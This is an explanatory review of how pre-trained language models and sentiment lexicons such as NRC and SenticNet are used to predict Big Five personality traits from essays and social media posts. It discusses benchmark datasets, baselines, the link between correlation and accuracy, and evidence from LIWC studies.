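# Predicting Big Five personality traits from text with pre-trained language models and sentiment knowledge bases

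## What is predicted, from which texts, and how success is measured

Text-based personality prediction uses software to estimate a person's psychological traits from their writing. Most academic work on it targets the Big Five, the five trait dimensions that psychologists most widely accept as a description of how people differ. Systems usually rely on a pre-trained language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of general text before being applied to personality. Some also use a sentiment knowledge base, which lists the emotional value of words and phrases, in the hope that a person's emotional vocabulary carries information about their temperament.

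Between 1997 and 2004, the psychologists James Pennebaker and Laura King collected essays from students who wrote for 20 minutes about whatever came to mind and also filled in a personality questionnaire. From the text of one essay, perhaps 700 words long, the software predicts whether the student is high or low on each of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers compare each prediction with the student's questionnaire result and count the matches across all the essays.

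Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and colleagues (2025), in *Text speaks louder*, surveyed studies that used either these essays or a set of forum posts, and found accuracies from barely above 50% to over 80%. Part of the spread comes from the models, and a good part comes from the labels, the texts and how accuracy is calculated.

### The Big Five and the questionnaires behind it

The five traits, often abbreviated OCEAN, are:

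- Openness: curiosity, imagination, an appetite for art and ideas
- Conscientiousness: orderliness and self-discipline
- Extraversion: sociability and assertiveness
- Agreeableness: empathy, cooperation, care for social harmony
- Neuroticism: a tendency to experience distress (some tests score the opposite pole and call it emotional stability)

Each trait is a continuous score. Most people score near the middle, and psychologists who use the Big Five do not sort them into extraverts and introverts.

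The trait scores come from questionnaires. The BFI-2, a common one, has 60 items, 12 for each trait. Each item is a short statement, and respondents rate how well it describes them on a five-point scale. The researcher reverses the ratings of statements that indicate a low level of the trait, such as "tends to be quiet" for extraversion, and averages the 12 ratings to get the trait score. Some tests convert the average to a percentile, the share of a comparison group who scored lower. Shorter forms of the same questionnaire have 30 or 10 items and give a coarser measurement.

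Psychologists call a score of this kind a self-report. In an observer report, someone who knows the person, or a rater who has read their text, fills in the scores. Nearly all the systems in this field learn from self-reports, so a successful prediction matches what people think of themselves, which may differ from how their friends, or strangers who meet them only online, see them.

Whether a person's writing reveals their Big Five traits is an empirical question, even though psychologists derived the traits from language. They started from the lexical hypothesis, the idea that every important difference between people is eventually encoded in a language's vocabulary, and looked for groups of descriptive words that go together. As Saeteros and colleagues point out, that hypothesis is about the whole vocabulary of a language, so it does not imply that one student's stray thoughts show how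 conscientious that student is.

### How a language model turns an essay into numbers

Most of the benchmark work uses BERT, which Google released in 2018, or a close relative such as RoBERTa. Both are smaller and older than today's chat models, but they are free to download and run on modest hardware.

BERT splits a text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one (768 numbers in the standard version). At this point, the list for "down" is the same wherever the word occurs. Twelve layers of computation then revise each list based on the other tokens to its left and right, so "down" gets different numbers in "I feel down" and "I sat down". The revised lists are called contextual embeddings. BERT's developers set the values inside the layers by pre-training the network on a task unrelated to personality. They hid words in an enormous number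 of sentences and adjusted the network until it became good at filling the gaps.

To get one embedding for a whole essay, researchers either average the token embeddings or use the embedding of a special marker at the start of the text. They can then leave BERT frozen and train only a small classifier on its output, or fine-tune BERT by continuing to train it on the labelled essays. Mehta, Fatehi and colleagues took the first approach in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down*, using a network with 768 inputs and 50 hidden units, which has about 38,000 adjustable values. Saeteros and colleagues fine-tuned. Fine-tuning lets the embeddings shift towards whatever distinguishes the traits, but it adjusts over 100 million values using fewer than 2,500 essays, so the model can easily memorise quirks of the training texts.

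BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at once, and the median student essay is 726 words long, so more than half of the essays do not fit. Many researchers cut the text off at the limit. Mehta and colleagues compared the first 512 tokens, the last 512, and the first 256 joined to the last 256. Saeteros and colleagues kept the whole essay by dividing it into fragments of 256 words. However, each fragment then carries the trait label of the whole person, even though the roughly seven minutes of writing it represents may show no sign of the trait.

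### What lexicons and SenticNet contain

A sentiment lexicon lists words with scores for positive or negative tone, or for particular emotions. Personality research repeatedly uses the NRC Emotion Lexicon. It covers 14,182 English words, according to National Research Council Canada's *Sentiment And Emotion Lexicons*, and its categories are anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust, plus positive and negative. Mohammad and Turney (2011), in *NRC Emotion Lexicon*, name personality identification among its uses.

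Each line of the NRC lexicon file holds a word, a category, and a 1 or a 0 for whether the two are associated. The sample entries in the textbook chapter *Sentiment analysis with tidy data* list "abandon" under fear, sadness and negative, and "abacus" under trust. According to National Research Council Canada's *NRC Word-Emotion Association Lexicon* (2011), crowd workers made at least three judgements for each sense of a word, and the compilers then gave each word the emotions of all its senses. "Present" is therefore a joy word, presumably because it can mean a gift, and a program that counts joy words in Jane Austen's *Emma* counts it 89 times, whichever sense Austen intended. Single-word lists also miss negation, so the "good" in "no good" still counts as good.

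A sentiment knowledge base scores multi-word concepts and links them to emotions and to one another. The main example is SenticNet. SenticNet's *Sentic Computing* explains the need for multi-word concepts with "cloud computing", which a program reading word by word would split and associate with weather. For each concept, SenticNet stores a polarity between −1 and +1, a handful of related concepts, and values on four emotion dimensions: introspection, temper, attitude and sensitivity. Older papers call the dimensions pleasantness, attention, sensitivity and aptitude. In the sample entries of sentibank's *SenticNet*, "a1" is related to "finest", "prime" and "superior", and "clean" is related to "immaculate" and has a mild positive emotion, contentment. The first version, in 2010, had about 6,000 concepts. SenticNet 7, in 2022, had 300,000 concepts and 24 emotion labels.

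The entries rest on a chain of definitions, which *SenticNet 7* (Cambria, Liu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with the word "murdered". The system reduces it to killing a person, killing to deactivating a life, and deactivating to terminating a process, which is a change from existence to non-existence. The system associates this change with three negative emotions: fear and anger towards whoever caused it, and sadness for whoever suffered it. The appeal is that a person can inspect every step, which nobody can do with BERT's 768 numbers.

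Individual scores can still be strange. The PyPI page for *Sentic*, a software package that queries the current SenticNet 9 (2026), shows a polarity of 0.995 for "Shirley is such a cute girl", with the mood tag "delight" and related concepts such as "adore" and "petite". That result is reasonable, but the same page shows a polarity of 0.953 for "Use same object to get polarity on another text", which is a neutral instruction to a programmer.

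To use such resources on an essay, a program looks up every word or phrase that has an entry and averages the values. Mehta and colleagues got eight numbers per essay from the NRC lexicon this way and five from SenticNet. The program then combines the averages with the language model's embedding, a step researchers call fusion. The simplest version puts the two lists of numbers end to end and gives the combined list to the classifier. *Sentiment analysis with tidy data* notes that positive and negative words tend to cancel out to about zero when averaged over many paragraphs, and a 700-word essay is long enough for that to be a concern.

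### Four collections of labelled text

Researchers call the student texts described above Essays, and they are the standard benchmark for the Big Five. Published copies differ slightly in size, and most papers count 2,467 or 2,468 essays. Each student is labeled high or low on each trait, and the labels are almost evenly split. For example, 1,253 students are high on conscientiousness and 1,214 are low. The benchmark is narrow because its texts are all 20-minute assignments by students, which are unlike most other writing.

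myPersonality came from a Facebook application whose users took a personality test and shared their status updates. The full collection was large, but it is no longer available to researchers. What circulates is a sample of about 250 users, with both continuous scores and binary labels. Once researchers merge each user's posts into one text, the median length is about 318 words. With so few people, chance alone moves the results. If a model's true accuracy is 60%, its measured accuracy on 250 people will often land anywhere from 54% to 66%. On the full Essays set the corresponding range is about 58% to 62%.

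PANDORA is much larger. *PANDORA Talks* (Gjurković, Karan and colleagues, 2020) describes 17.6 million comments by 10,288 users of the discussion site Reddit, and Big Five scores for 1,608 of them. These 1,608 users had taken tests online and posted their results in comments as raw scores, percentiles, or phrases such as "rock-bottom". The team matched comments to at least 12 different tests, put the scores on a common percentile scale, and discarded results from services that had themselves guessed personality from text, because including them would have made the exercise circular. The users who posted results are unusual, averaging the 37th percentile for extraversion and the 62nd for openness. They did not individually consent to the study, but the team relied on an ethics code's exemption for archival research, and an academic review board approved the work.

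The Kaggle forum set has 8,675 records, each containing the last 50 posts of one member of the PersonalityCafe forum. Its labels are Myers-Briggs types, not Big five scores. Myers-Briggs sorts people into 16 types by four either-or choices: introverted or extraverted, sensing or intuitive, thinking or feeling, judging or perceiving. Most personality psychologists reject the test for its low validity. The two systems overlap, though. Among the 393 PANDORA users with both kinds of score, Gjurković and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between the introverted type and Big Five extraversion (−0.75, on a scale explained below), and weaker links for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness. Neuroticism has no counterpart among the four choices. Papers nonetheless often report Essays and Kaggle results side by side, and the Kaggle figures look better. Forum members also tend to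 mention their own type in their posts, which gives a model part of the answer.

### Cutting a score into high and low

Researchers usually give models yes-or-no labels for three of these four collections, and they commonly convert PANDORA's scores to such labels too. They pick a threshold on the continuous scale, often the median, and label everyone above it high.

Suppose the threshold on a five-point scale is 3.5. Students who score 3.4 and 3.6 get opposite labels, although their scores differ by only one or two ratings on a questionnaire and the difference might vanish if they took it again a week later, while students who score 3.6 and 5.0 get the same label. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in five is within a quarter of a standard deviation of the median, where labels are close to random. Mehta and colleagues list this as a limitation of their results and call for datasets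 with continuous scores.

The choice of threshold also changes what "high" means. In *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) noticed that the myPersonality threshold falls at the peak of a skewed distribution, so many people labelled "low" lean mildly towards the trait. For PANDORA, they set a strict threshold so that only clear cases were labelled "high". Of their 14,221 Reddit texts, 2,512 were labelled high on conscientiousness.

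### Accuracy and the majority baseline

Accuracy is the share of texts for which the predicted label matches the true one. Taken alone it means little, because a program can score well by ignoring the text. The majority baseline is the accuracy of always giving the more common label. The label counts that Di Cursi and colleagues report yield the following baselines, in per cent:

| Collection | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
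|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 51.5 | 50.8 | 51.7 | 53.1 | 50.0 |
| myPersonality (about 250 users) | 70.4 | 52.0 | 61.6 | 53.6 | 60.4 |
| PANDORA (their threshold) | 54.8 | 82.3 | 79.6 | 81.2 | 62.5 |

An accuracy of 80% for agreeableness would be very high on Essays, but on this version of PANDORA it would be slightly worse than always predicting the more common class. The Kaggle set is also imbalanced, with 85% intuitive types and 77% introverts. One of the models that Mehta and colleagues tested there, a standard classifier on top of BERT embeddings, reached 77.0% on introversion against extraversion, the same accuracy as always predicting introversion.

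### Correlation, and how to convert it to accuracy

Psychologists rarely use accuracy. They keep the continuous scores and compute the correlation, r, between predicted and measured values. They convert each score to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average of its set, then multiply each person's two converted scores and average the products. An r of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship, 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means a perfect negative one.

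So one group of researchers reports "60% accuracy" and another reports "r = 0.30", and the two sound like very different achievements. They are about the same. When both sets of scores are normally distributed (the bell curve again, here for the two jointly) and both are split at the median,

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The reason is geometric. Call the questionnaire score X and the predicted score Y, both in standard deviations from their averages. Then Y = rX + √(1 − r²)·Z, where Z is random noise unrelated to X. Plot every person as a point with coordinates X and Z. The cloud of points is round, so all directions from its centre are equally likely. One line through the centre (X = 0) separates high from low questionnaire scores, and another (Y = 0) separates high from low predictions. The angle between the lines is arccos(r), for any r above zero. The prediction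 is wrong only for people in the two opposite wedges between the lines, and those wedges take up arccos(r)/π of the full circle. Subtracting that from 1 gives the formula.

For r = 0.30 the arcsine is 0.305. Divided by π that is 0.097, and adding one half gives 0.597, or about 60%. Among 100 students, the software labels 60 correctly where a coin would get 50. Other values:

| r | Accuracy at a median split |
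|---|---|
| 0.10 | 53% |
| 0.20 | 56% |
| 0.30 | 60% |
| 0.40 | 63% |
| 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.81 | 80% |

Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, used the same conversion to calculate how often, in a randomly chosen pair of people, the one who scores higher on the first measure also scores higher on the second. With r = 0.30, this again happens about 60% of the time.

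The formula suits Essays fairly well because its labels are close to evenly split. It fails for uneven labels like those in the PANDORA row above, where 82% accuracy is possible even when r = 0. Correlations computed from high/low labels also aren't directly comparable with those computed from full scores. Splitting a normal variable at its median multiplies its correlation with another normal variable by √(2/π), about 0.80, so an r of 0.30 falls to 0.24 for the same predictions.

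The formula can also convert accuracy into a correlation, which helps in judging the highest reported accuracies. An accuracy of 80% on evenly split labels corresponds to r = 0.81. If students took the same questionnaire twice and their two sets of scores correlated at 0.80, their high/low labels would agree about 80% of the time. On that assumption, a program with 80% accuracy on Essays would predict a student's questionnaire label from 20 minutes of stream-of-consciousness writing about as well as a second sitting of the questionnaire would.

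## Correlational studies: do emotion words track personality?

People high in neuroticism tend to feel worried, sad or irritable, and researchers have long linked extraversion to positive feelings. If people write about what they feel, the emotion words in a text should carry some information about both traits. The lexical hypothesis can't show whether one person's emotion words are linked to their personality, because it concerns the vocabulary of a whole language. Psychologists were testing this link with word counts in the 1990s, long before neural networks used SenticNet scores. Their results are a good guide to how much sentiment can contribute to the newer systems.

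### Traits, moods and audiences

Emotion words reflect a trait indirectly, through what the writer feels at the time, so the correlation between trait and words can be weak even when both links are fairly strong. Suppose neuroticism correlates at 0.4 with how bad students feel during the 20 minutes of writing, and this feeling correlates at 0.4 with their share of negative emotion words. If the trait is linked to the words only through this feeling, neuroticism correlates with the words at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

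Mood varies for many reasons besides personality. PsyPost's *New research finds our vocabularies can act as a window* (2020) describes a study in which students who used a wider variety of words for sadness grew sadder, but not more worried or angry. Students with a wider negative vocabulary also reported more neuroticism and depression. Negative vocabulary is therefore linked to both passing moods and lasting traits, and one essay gives little basis for telling them apart. Topic also matters, since a student who spends the essay recounting a war film will use many words for fear and anger.

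The audience can matter even more. Mehl, Robbins and Holleran (2012), in *How Taking a Word for a Word Can Be Problematic*, collected two samples of language from each of 90 psychology students. Each student wrote a private stream-of-consciousness essay, following almost the same instructions as in Pennebaker and King's collection. For two days, each also wore a recorder that switched on for 30 seconds about five times an hour, and assistants transcribed what the students said.

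In the essays, neuroticism correlated at 0.27 with negative emotion words and at −0.22 with positive ones. In conversation, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.13, neither distinguishable from zero. Extraversion had almost no correlation with positive emotion words in either setting (0.03 and 0.05), but it correlated at 0.31 with how much the students talked. A student's rate of negative emotion words in the essay hardly predicted their rate in conversation (r = 0.18).

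With a sample of only ninety people, the true correlation behind that 0.27 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.45. Some links also held in both settings. For example, students who swore more, in writing or in conversation, rated themselves as less agreeable. Still, few of the signs of neuroticism that a model learns from private essays may appear in what the same people say to others.

### Word counts in essays and on Facebook

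Most of this research uses Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that calculates what percentage of a text's words fall into each of several dozen categories. Some categories cover emotions, such as anger or positive emotion, and others cover grammar or topics, such as pronouns, family and work.

Pennebaker and King published one of the first large applications of LIWC to personality in 1999. *Too good to be true?* (2020) reports the correlations they found in stream-of-consciousness essays by 1,203 students. Neuroticism correlated with negative emotion words at 0.16. Extraversion correlated with positive emotion words at 0.15 and with references to other people at 0.12.

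An r of 0.16 corresponds to a difference of about one word per essay. The students in Mehl and colleagues' study wrote 766 words on average, of which 1.9%, or about 15 words, were negative emotion words. The standard deviation was one percentage point, or about 8 words. A student one standard deviation above average in neuroticism would therefore write, on average, 0.16 × 8 ≈ 1.3 more negative emotion words, which is the difference the software has to detect.

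Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, had far more text. They used the full myPersonality collection from Facebook, when it was still available, and kept about 75,000 volunteers who had each written at least 1,000 words. These volunteers averaged 4,129 words over 206 status updates. Besides the LIWC categories, they examined 24,530 words and short phrases drawn from the posts themselves, plus 2,000 topics, which are groups of words that an algorithm found occurring together. They adjusted the correlations for age and gender, which also affect word choice.

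Some results fit the emotional account of the traits. People high in neuroticism wrote "depressed", "hate" and "sick of" more often than others, and emotionally stable people wrote "blessed". However, many of the words that distinguished the groups name activities, not feelings. Emotionally stable people mentioned sports, the beach and church. Extraverts wrote "party", while introverts wrote "computer", "reading" and "anime". A sentiment lexicon would miss "computer" because the word has no obvious emotional tone.

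The team also compared their LIWC results with those of an earlier study of several hundred bloggers. Most correlations had the same sign in both studies, but about half of those for openness had opposite signs.

### Pooling the studies

*The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (Koutsoumpis et al., 2022), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined 31 samples totaling 85,724 people and examined 52 LIWC categories. For self-reported traits, each trait's strongest correlation with a category was between 0.08 and 0.14 in absolute value. Together, the categories explained an average of 5.1% of the variation in trait scores. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.23, or an accuracy of about 57% on evenly split labels.

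Most of those 85,724 people are the Facebook users whom Schwartz and colleagues studied, so the meta-analysis is not independent evidence. Its correlations also slightly overstate predictive accuracy, because they are corrected for measurement error in the questionnaires. For example, the correlation between anger words and agreeableness is −0.11 in the raw data and −0.14 after correction.

The supplement to *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment* lists every category. These are the corrected correlations for emotion words, with the signs for emotional stability reversed to give neuroticism:

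| Trait | Positive words, self-report | Negative words, self-report | Positive words, observers | Negative words, observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.05 | −0.12 | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Extraversion | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Agreeableness | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.19 | −0.35 |
| Neuroticism | −0.02 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.26 |

As predicted, negative words go with neuroticism and positive words with extraversion. But in self-reports, negative words are just as closely related to low conscientiousness, and nearly as closely to low agreeableness. A gloomy or angry text is therefore weak evidence about all three traits, and a count of negative words can't distinguish between them. Emotion words give almost no information about openness, whose best single sign is the use of long words (0.11).

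The correlations also change with the setting. Anger words correlated with conscientiousness at −0.15 in informal language, such as social media posts, and at −0.05 in more formal language. The correlation between negative emotion words and neuroticism was weaker in more recent publications, by about 0.006 per year.

Other attempts to reproduce links between words and traits have had mixed results. Moreno, Martínez Huertas and colleagues (2021) pooled 23 independent estimates in *Can personality traits be measured by analyzing written language?*. Several of the same researchers then tried and failed to cross-validate the LIWC links, that is, to show that relationships found in one set of people hold in another (Martínez-Huertas, Moreno and colleagues, 2022, *A Failed Cross-Validation Study*). *Linguistic measures of personality in group discussions* (2022), which analysed the speech of 340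 people playing group games, also found fewer links than earlier work had.

### Why observers' ratings fit the words better

The table's last two columns come from observer reports, and most of the numbers are much larger than those for self-reports. Koutsoumpis and colleagues found that the strongest correlation for each trait had a magnitude between 0.18 and 0.39, and that the LIWC categories explained 38.5% of the variation in observers' ratings, over seven times the figure for self-reports. Only five studies with 1,637 people provided observer ratings, so the estimates are rough. The correlation between swear words and agreeableness, −0.39, has a confidence interval from −0.71 to −0.07.

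Part of the gap probably comes from how observers form their judgements. Raters who know a person only through posts or recordings have little besides the words to go on. If they conclude from frequent swearing that the writer is disagreeable, the correlation reflects their inference and may reveal little about the writer. This seems to happen with extraversion, where the use of negative emotion words correlated at 0.12 with observer ratings but at −0.03 with self-reports.

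Two of the five studies allow a direct comparison between observers' ratings and self-reports. The supplement reports a weighted average agreement of 0.16 for extraversion and between 0.05 and 0.08 for the other traits. The larger study had one rater for each of 942 people. The smaller study had six raters and 96 people, and agreement ranged from 0.21 to 0.41, so pooling several raters probably helps.

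In 20 of the 260 pairs of trait and word category, the word category correlated with both self-reports and observer reports of the trait. These pairs include negative emotion words for conscientiousness and agreeableness, positive emotion words for extraversion, and "I" and similar pronouns for neuroticism. In *Using Linguistic Cues for the Automatic Recognition of Personality*, Mairesse, Walker and colleagues (2007) found that models trained on observers' ratings outperformed models trained on self-reports. However, models trained on observers' ratings predict the impression a person makes.

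### SenticNet values in the student essays

LIWC works with lists of single words. SenticNet's multi-word concepts and graded emotion values might in principle capture more, and Mehta and colleagues measured how closely they track the traits on Essays. They correlated each essay's average SenticNet values with the students' high/low labels:

| Trait | Pleasantness | Attention | Sensitivity | Aptitude | Polarity |
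|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.041 | 0.113 | −0.011 | −0.045 | 0.000 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.066 | −0.026 | −0.052 | 0.112 | 0.081 |
| Extraversion | 0.032 | 0.013 | −0.064 | 0.052 | 0.037 |
| Agreeableness | 0.025 | −0.007 | −0.034 | 0.081 | 0.056 |
| Neuroticism | −0.075 | −0.017 | −0.022 | −0.020 | −0.058 |

With 2,468 essays, a correlation smaller than about 0.04 in magnitude is indistinguishable from zero. Twelve of the 25 correlations fall below that threshold, including the one between pleasantness and extraversion. Pleasantness does correlate with lower neuroticism, but only at −0.075. The largest correlations are between attention and openness and between aptitude and conscientiousness, neither of which one would expect from the emotional definitions of neuroticism and extraversion.

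High/low labels weaken correlations, as described in the previous section. Dividing by 0.80 to correct for this changes −0.075 to −0.09 and 0.113 to 0.14. The corrected values are about the size of the LIWC correlations in the meta-analysis, so SenticNet's richer entries don't seem to have produced stronger correlations.

Plain word counts did about as well as SenticNet on the same essays. Anger words correlated with neuroticism at 0.077. Swear words correlated with agreeableness at −0.117, stronger than any SenticNet correlation for that trait, and words like "I" and "me" correlated with openness at −0.136.

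### How weak cues add up

On its own, a correlation of −0.09 would let a program label about 53 students in 100 correctly as high or low on neuroticism, where guessing gives 50. But nobody has to use one cue alone. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that a cue accounts for, and when cues are unrelated to one another these shares add. The best weighted combination then correlates with the trait at

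R = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₖ²)

Nine unrelated cues with correlations of 0.10 give R = 0.30, which means 60% accuracy.

Applying this to SenticNet's four emotion dimensions gives an estimate of how accurate a predictor using sentiment alone would be. Polarity is left out because it summarises the same emotional information. Assuming the dimensions are unrelated, and with the same adjustment for high/low labels, accuracy on Essays would be about 53% for neuroticism, 54% for extraversion and agreeableness, 55% for openness and 56% for conscientiousness. Always predicting the majority label already gives 53% for agreeableness.

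Cues that overlap add up much more slowly. If k cues each correlate at r with the trait and at c with one another, then

R² = k·r² / (1 + (k − 1)·c)

Nine cues that each correlate with a trait at 0.10 give a combined R of 0.30 if they are uncorrelated with one another, but only 0.16 if they correlate with one another at 0.3. Adding more cues of the same kind could never raise R above 0.18. Emotion categories overlap, sometimes severely. The supplement reports that LIWC's general category for emotional words correlated at 0.87 with its positive emotion category, and that the statistical model broke down until the team dropped one of the two. Grammatical words and content words, by contrast, carry largely separate information. Grammatical words alone explain 1.3% of the variation in self-reported traits, content words alone explain 3.7%, and all the categories together explain 5.1%.

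Using a wider variety of language features improves prediction, as Schwartz and colleagues found with Facebook data. They trained models on three quarters of their volunteers and tested them on the remaining quarter. With LIWC categories alone, predictions correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.21 for neuroticism, 0.25 for agreeableness, 0.27 for extraversion, and 0.29 for conscientiousness and openness. With words, phrases and topics, the correlations rose to between 0.31 (neuroticism and agreeableness) and 0.42 (openness). These models combined thousands of words that each carry very little information about personality, and their correlations correspond to roughly 60% to 64% accuracy on evenly split labels.

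Combining so many cues takes data from a lot of people, because the model has to learn a weight for each cue. The same team repeated its gender analysis on smaller random samples and counted the words and phrases still reliably linked to gender. It found none with 50 people, 7 with 500, 1,489 with 5,000 and 13,152 with 50,000. The Essays dataset has fewer than 2,500 students, so chance alone can shift each correlation by about 0.04, half the size of many of the real effects. This is one reason to start from a pre-trained model. Its embeddings already place words of similar meaning close together, so a classifier does not have to learn about each word separately.

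It is also hard to tell which cues a model has learned from so few essays. Mehta and colleagues found that words about causes, such as "because", were among the three most influential features in their model of conscientiousness, although the correlation between these words and the trait was 0.003. They suggested that the effect might depend on combinations of features, but with so little data it might also be noise.

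Schwartz and colleagues then added the LIWC categories to their model of words, phrases and topics. None of the five correlations changed, to two decimal places. The categories were informative on their own, but they were counts of words that the model already had. Adding a sentiment lexicon to BERT could likewise leave its predictions no better, since BERT also processes the words that the lexicon scores.

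## Benchmark models that add sentiment scores to a language model

Researchers still had some reason to add sentiment scores to BERT. BERT's length limit cuts off the end of a typical student essay, but a program can look up every word in a sentiment lexicon. The lexicon also records people's judgements of which words are emotional, which a model may not learn from fewer than 2,500 essays. Most of the resulting systems extend one simple design.

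### From words to a prediction

The simplest fusion method appends the averaged lexicon scores to the language model's embedding and feeds the combined vector to a classifier with one output per trait.

The text "I love her, but it was a nightmare. I don't hate it." can serve as an example. One resource for the lookup is the NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (VAD) Lexicon, which rates words from negative to positive (valence), from calm to excited (arousal) and from weak to powerful (dominance). Its creator, Mohammad (2026), explains that ratings in the 2018 version run from 0 to 1. In that version, "love" has a valence of 1.000 and "nightmare" 0.005. For illustration, this example assumes a valence of 0.05 for "hate" and no entries for the other words.

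The average valence is (1.000 + 0.005 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.352. A full system would average arousal and dominance in the same way. If a resource has multi-word entries, the program also needs a rule for overlapping matches. Mehta and colleagues used the longest matching SenticNet concept, so "cloud computing" would count once, with no separate count for "cloud".

BERT turns the same text into 768 numbers, and appending the average valence gives 769. In practice, researchers append more features. Mehta and colleagues extracted 123 features per essay, including the SenticNet, NRC and VAD averages, and appending them all to BERT's embedding gives 891 numbers.

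The classifier multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results. For one trait,

z = w·h + v·s + b

where h is the embedding, s the sentiment averages, w and v the weights on each, and b a constant. A second formula, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns z into a probability between 0 and 1, and the system predicts "high" when p is above 0.5. Many systems place a hidden layer before this step, which lets the classifier use combinations of features. Some researchers train one network with five outputs, and others train five separate networks.

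Suppose the embedding and the constant together contribute 0.40 for neuroticism, and the weight on valence is −1, which is negative because positive words suggest low neuroticism. Then z = 0.40 − 0.352 = 0.048 and p = 0.51, so the system predicts that the writer is high on neuroticism.

That prediction depends on a mistake, because the lexicon matched "hate" and ignored "don't", giving "I don't hate it" the same score as "I hate it". Without the second sentence, the average valence would be 0.503, z would be about −0.10 and p would be 0.47, so the prediction would be "low". The error is larger for "I'm not happy", because "happy" has the highest possible valence, 1.000.

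A program could flip the score of any word that follows a negation, but this would give "don't hate" a valence of 0.95, close to that of "love". Larger lexicons help a little. The second version of the VAD lexicon (Mohammad, 2025) has more than 55,000 entries, including about 10,000 multi-word phrases, but no lexicon can include every negated phrase.

BERT can do better because its layers adjust the vector for "hate" based on the surrounding words, so a classifier can learn to treat "I don't hate it" differently from "I hate it". However, joining the embedding and the lexicon scores does not remove the lexicon's error. In the formula above, a given valence score shifts z by the same amount whatever the embedding contains, so the classifier can't discount the score only where a negation makes it wrong. A classifier with a hidden layer could in principle learn to do this, if the training essays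 contain enough examples.

Misreading one word matters much less in a full essay. If 100 words have entries, changing one word's score moves the average by at most 0.01. But averaging also dilutes the signal, so a student who writes one despairing sentence among forty ordinary ones ends up with nearly the same average as everyone else.

Training starts with random weights. The program predicts a probability for each labelled essay and computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this many times. The procedure treats the sentiment scores like any other input, so they get large weights only if they help to separate the training essays.

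### Filtering out unemotional sentences

Before BERT, Majumder, Poria and colleagues (2017) used a lexicon in another way, to choose which sentences of an essay to feed to a neural network. In *Deep Learning-Based Document Modeling for Personality Detection from Text*, they assumed that a sentence relevant to personality would have at least one emotionally charged word, so they discarded every sentence that contained none of the 6,468 words tagged in the NRC Emotion Lexicon with an emotion or as positive or negative.

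The rule is crude. It would keep a sentence about buying an abacus, because "abacus" has a trust tag. It would probably drop "I stayed in with my computer", although "computer" is one of the words that distinguished introverts on Facebook.

The remaining sentences went into a convolutional network, with each word represented by 300 numbers from word2vec, an older embedding that gives a word the same numbers in every context. The network applied 600 pattern detectors to each sentence, 200 each for single words, pairs and runs of three. It kept each detector's highest value in each sentence, then the highest across all sentences in the essay, which gave 600 numbers per essay. The team added 84 features devised by Mairesse and colleagues, such as LIWC categories and average sentence length, and computed them on the whole essay before removing any sentences. A classifier with one hidden layer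 turned the 684 numbers into a yes or no, and the team trained a separate network for each trait.

They tested the networks on Essays by ten-fold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the essays, testing on the remaining tenth, and repeating until every tenth had served as the test set. They used 2,467 of the 2,468 essays because one contained only the text "Err:508". Their best accuracies ranged from 56.7% for agreeableness to 62.7% for openness, but these figures use the best configuration for each trait separately. The single configuration that later papers usually quote averages 58.0% across the five traits.

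Majumder and colleagues wrote that filtering gave the best results for all five traits. Their own table of results doesn't quite support this, because the highest accuracy for conscientiousness, 57.3%, belongs to a configuration without the filter. The table also allows a direct test of the filter, since two classifiers appear both with and without it while the rest of the system stays the same. The second classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), looks for the boundary that separates the two groups with the widest margin. Accuracies are in per cent:

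| Classifier and input | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, all sentences | 61.8 | 55.7 | 54.2 | 54.6 | 57.6 |
| Neural network, filtered | 62.7 | 56.3 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 58.4 |
| SVM, all sentences | 59.5 | 56.1 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 56.7 |
| SVM, filtered | 58.9 | 55.1 | 55.7 | 52.4 | 55.6 |

The filter raised the neural classifier's accuracy on every trait, by 0.9 points on average, but lowered the SVM's accuracy on four of the five traits, by 0.7 points on average. Given the number of essays, differences this small could easily come from chance.

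Discarding a random half of each essay's sentences also beat keeping them all, and the team wrote that they had no plausible explanation for this. The network may have been memorising its training essays, on which it reached 98% accuracy against less than 60% on new ones, and shorter texts may have given it less to memorise. Whatever the reason, some of the filter's benefit may have come from shortening the text rather than from the emotion words.

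BERT soon replaced word2vec. In *Personality Trait Detection Using Bagged SVM over BERT Word Embedding Ensembles*, Kazameini, Fatehi and colleagues (2020) fed BERT embeddings and psycholinguistic features to a group of SVMs, each trained on a different random sample of the essays, and combined their predictions by voting. Average accuracy was 59%, about one percentage point higher than that of Majumder and colleagues' network, and the method needed far less computing power.

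### BERT sentences and a sentiment dictionary

Ren, Shen and colleagues (2021) argued that earlier neural systems extracted only keywords, ignored sentiment and could not handle words with several meanings. According to the abstract of *A sentiment-aware deep learning approach for personality detection from text*, their model feeds BERT sentence embeddings and emotional information from a sentiment dictionary into a neural network that predicts all the traits together.

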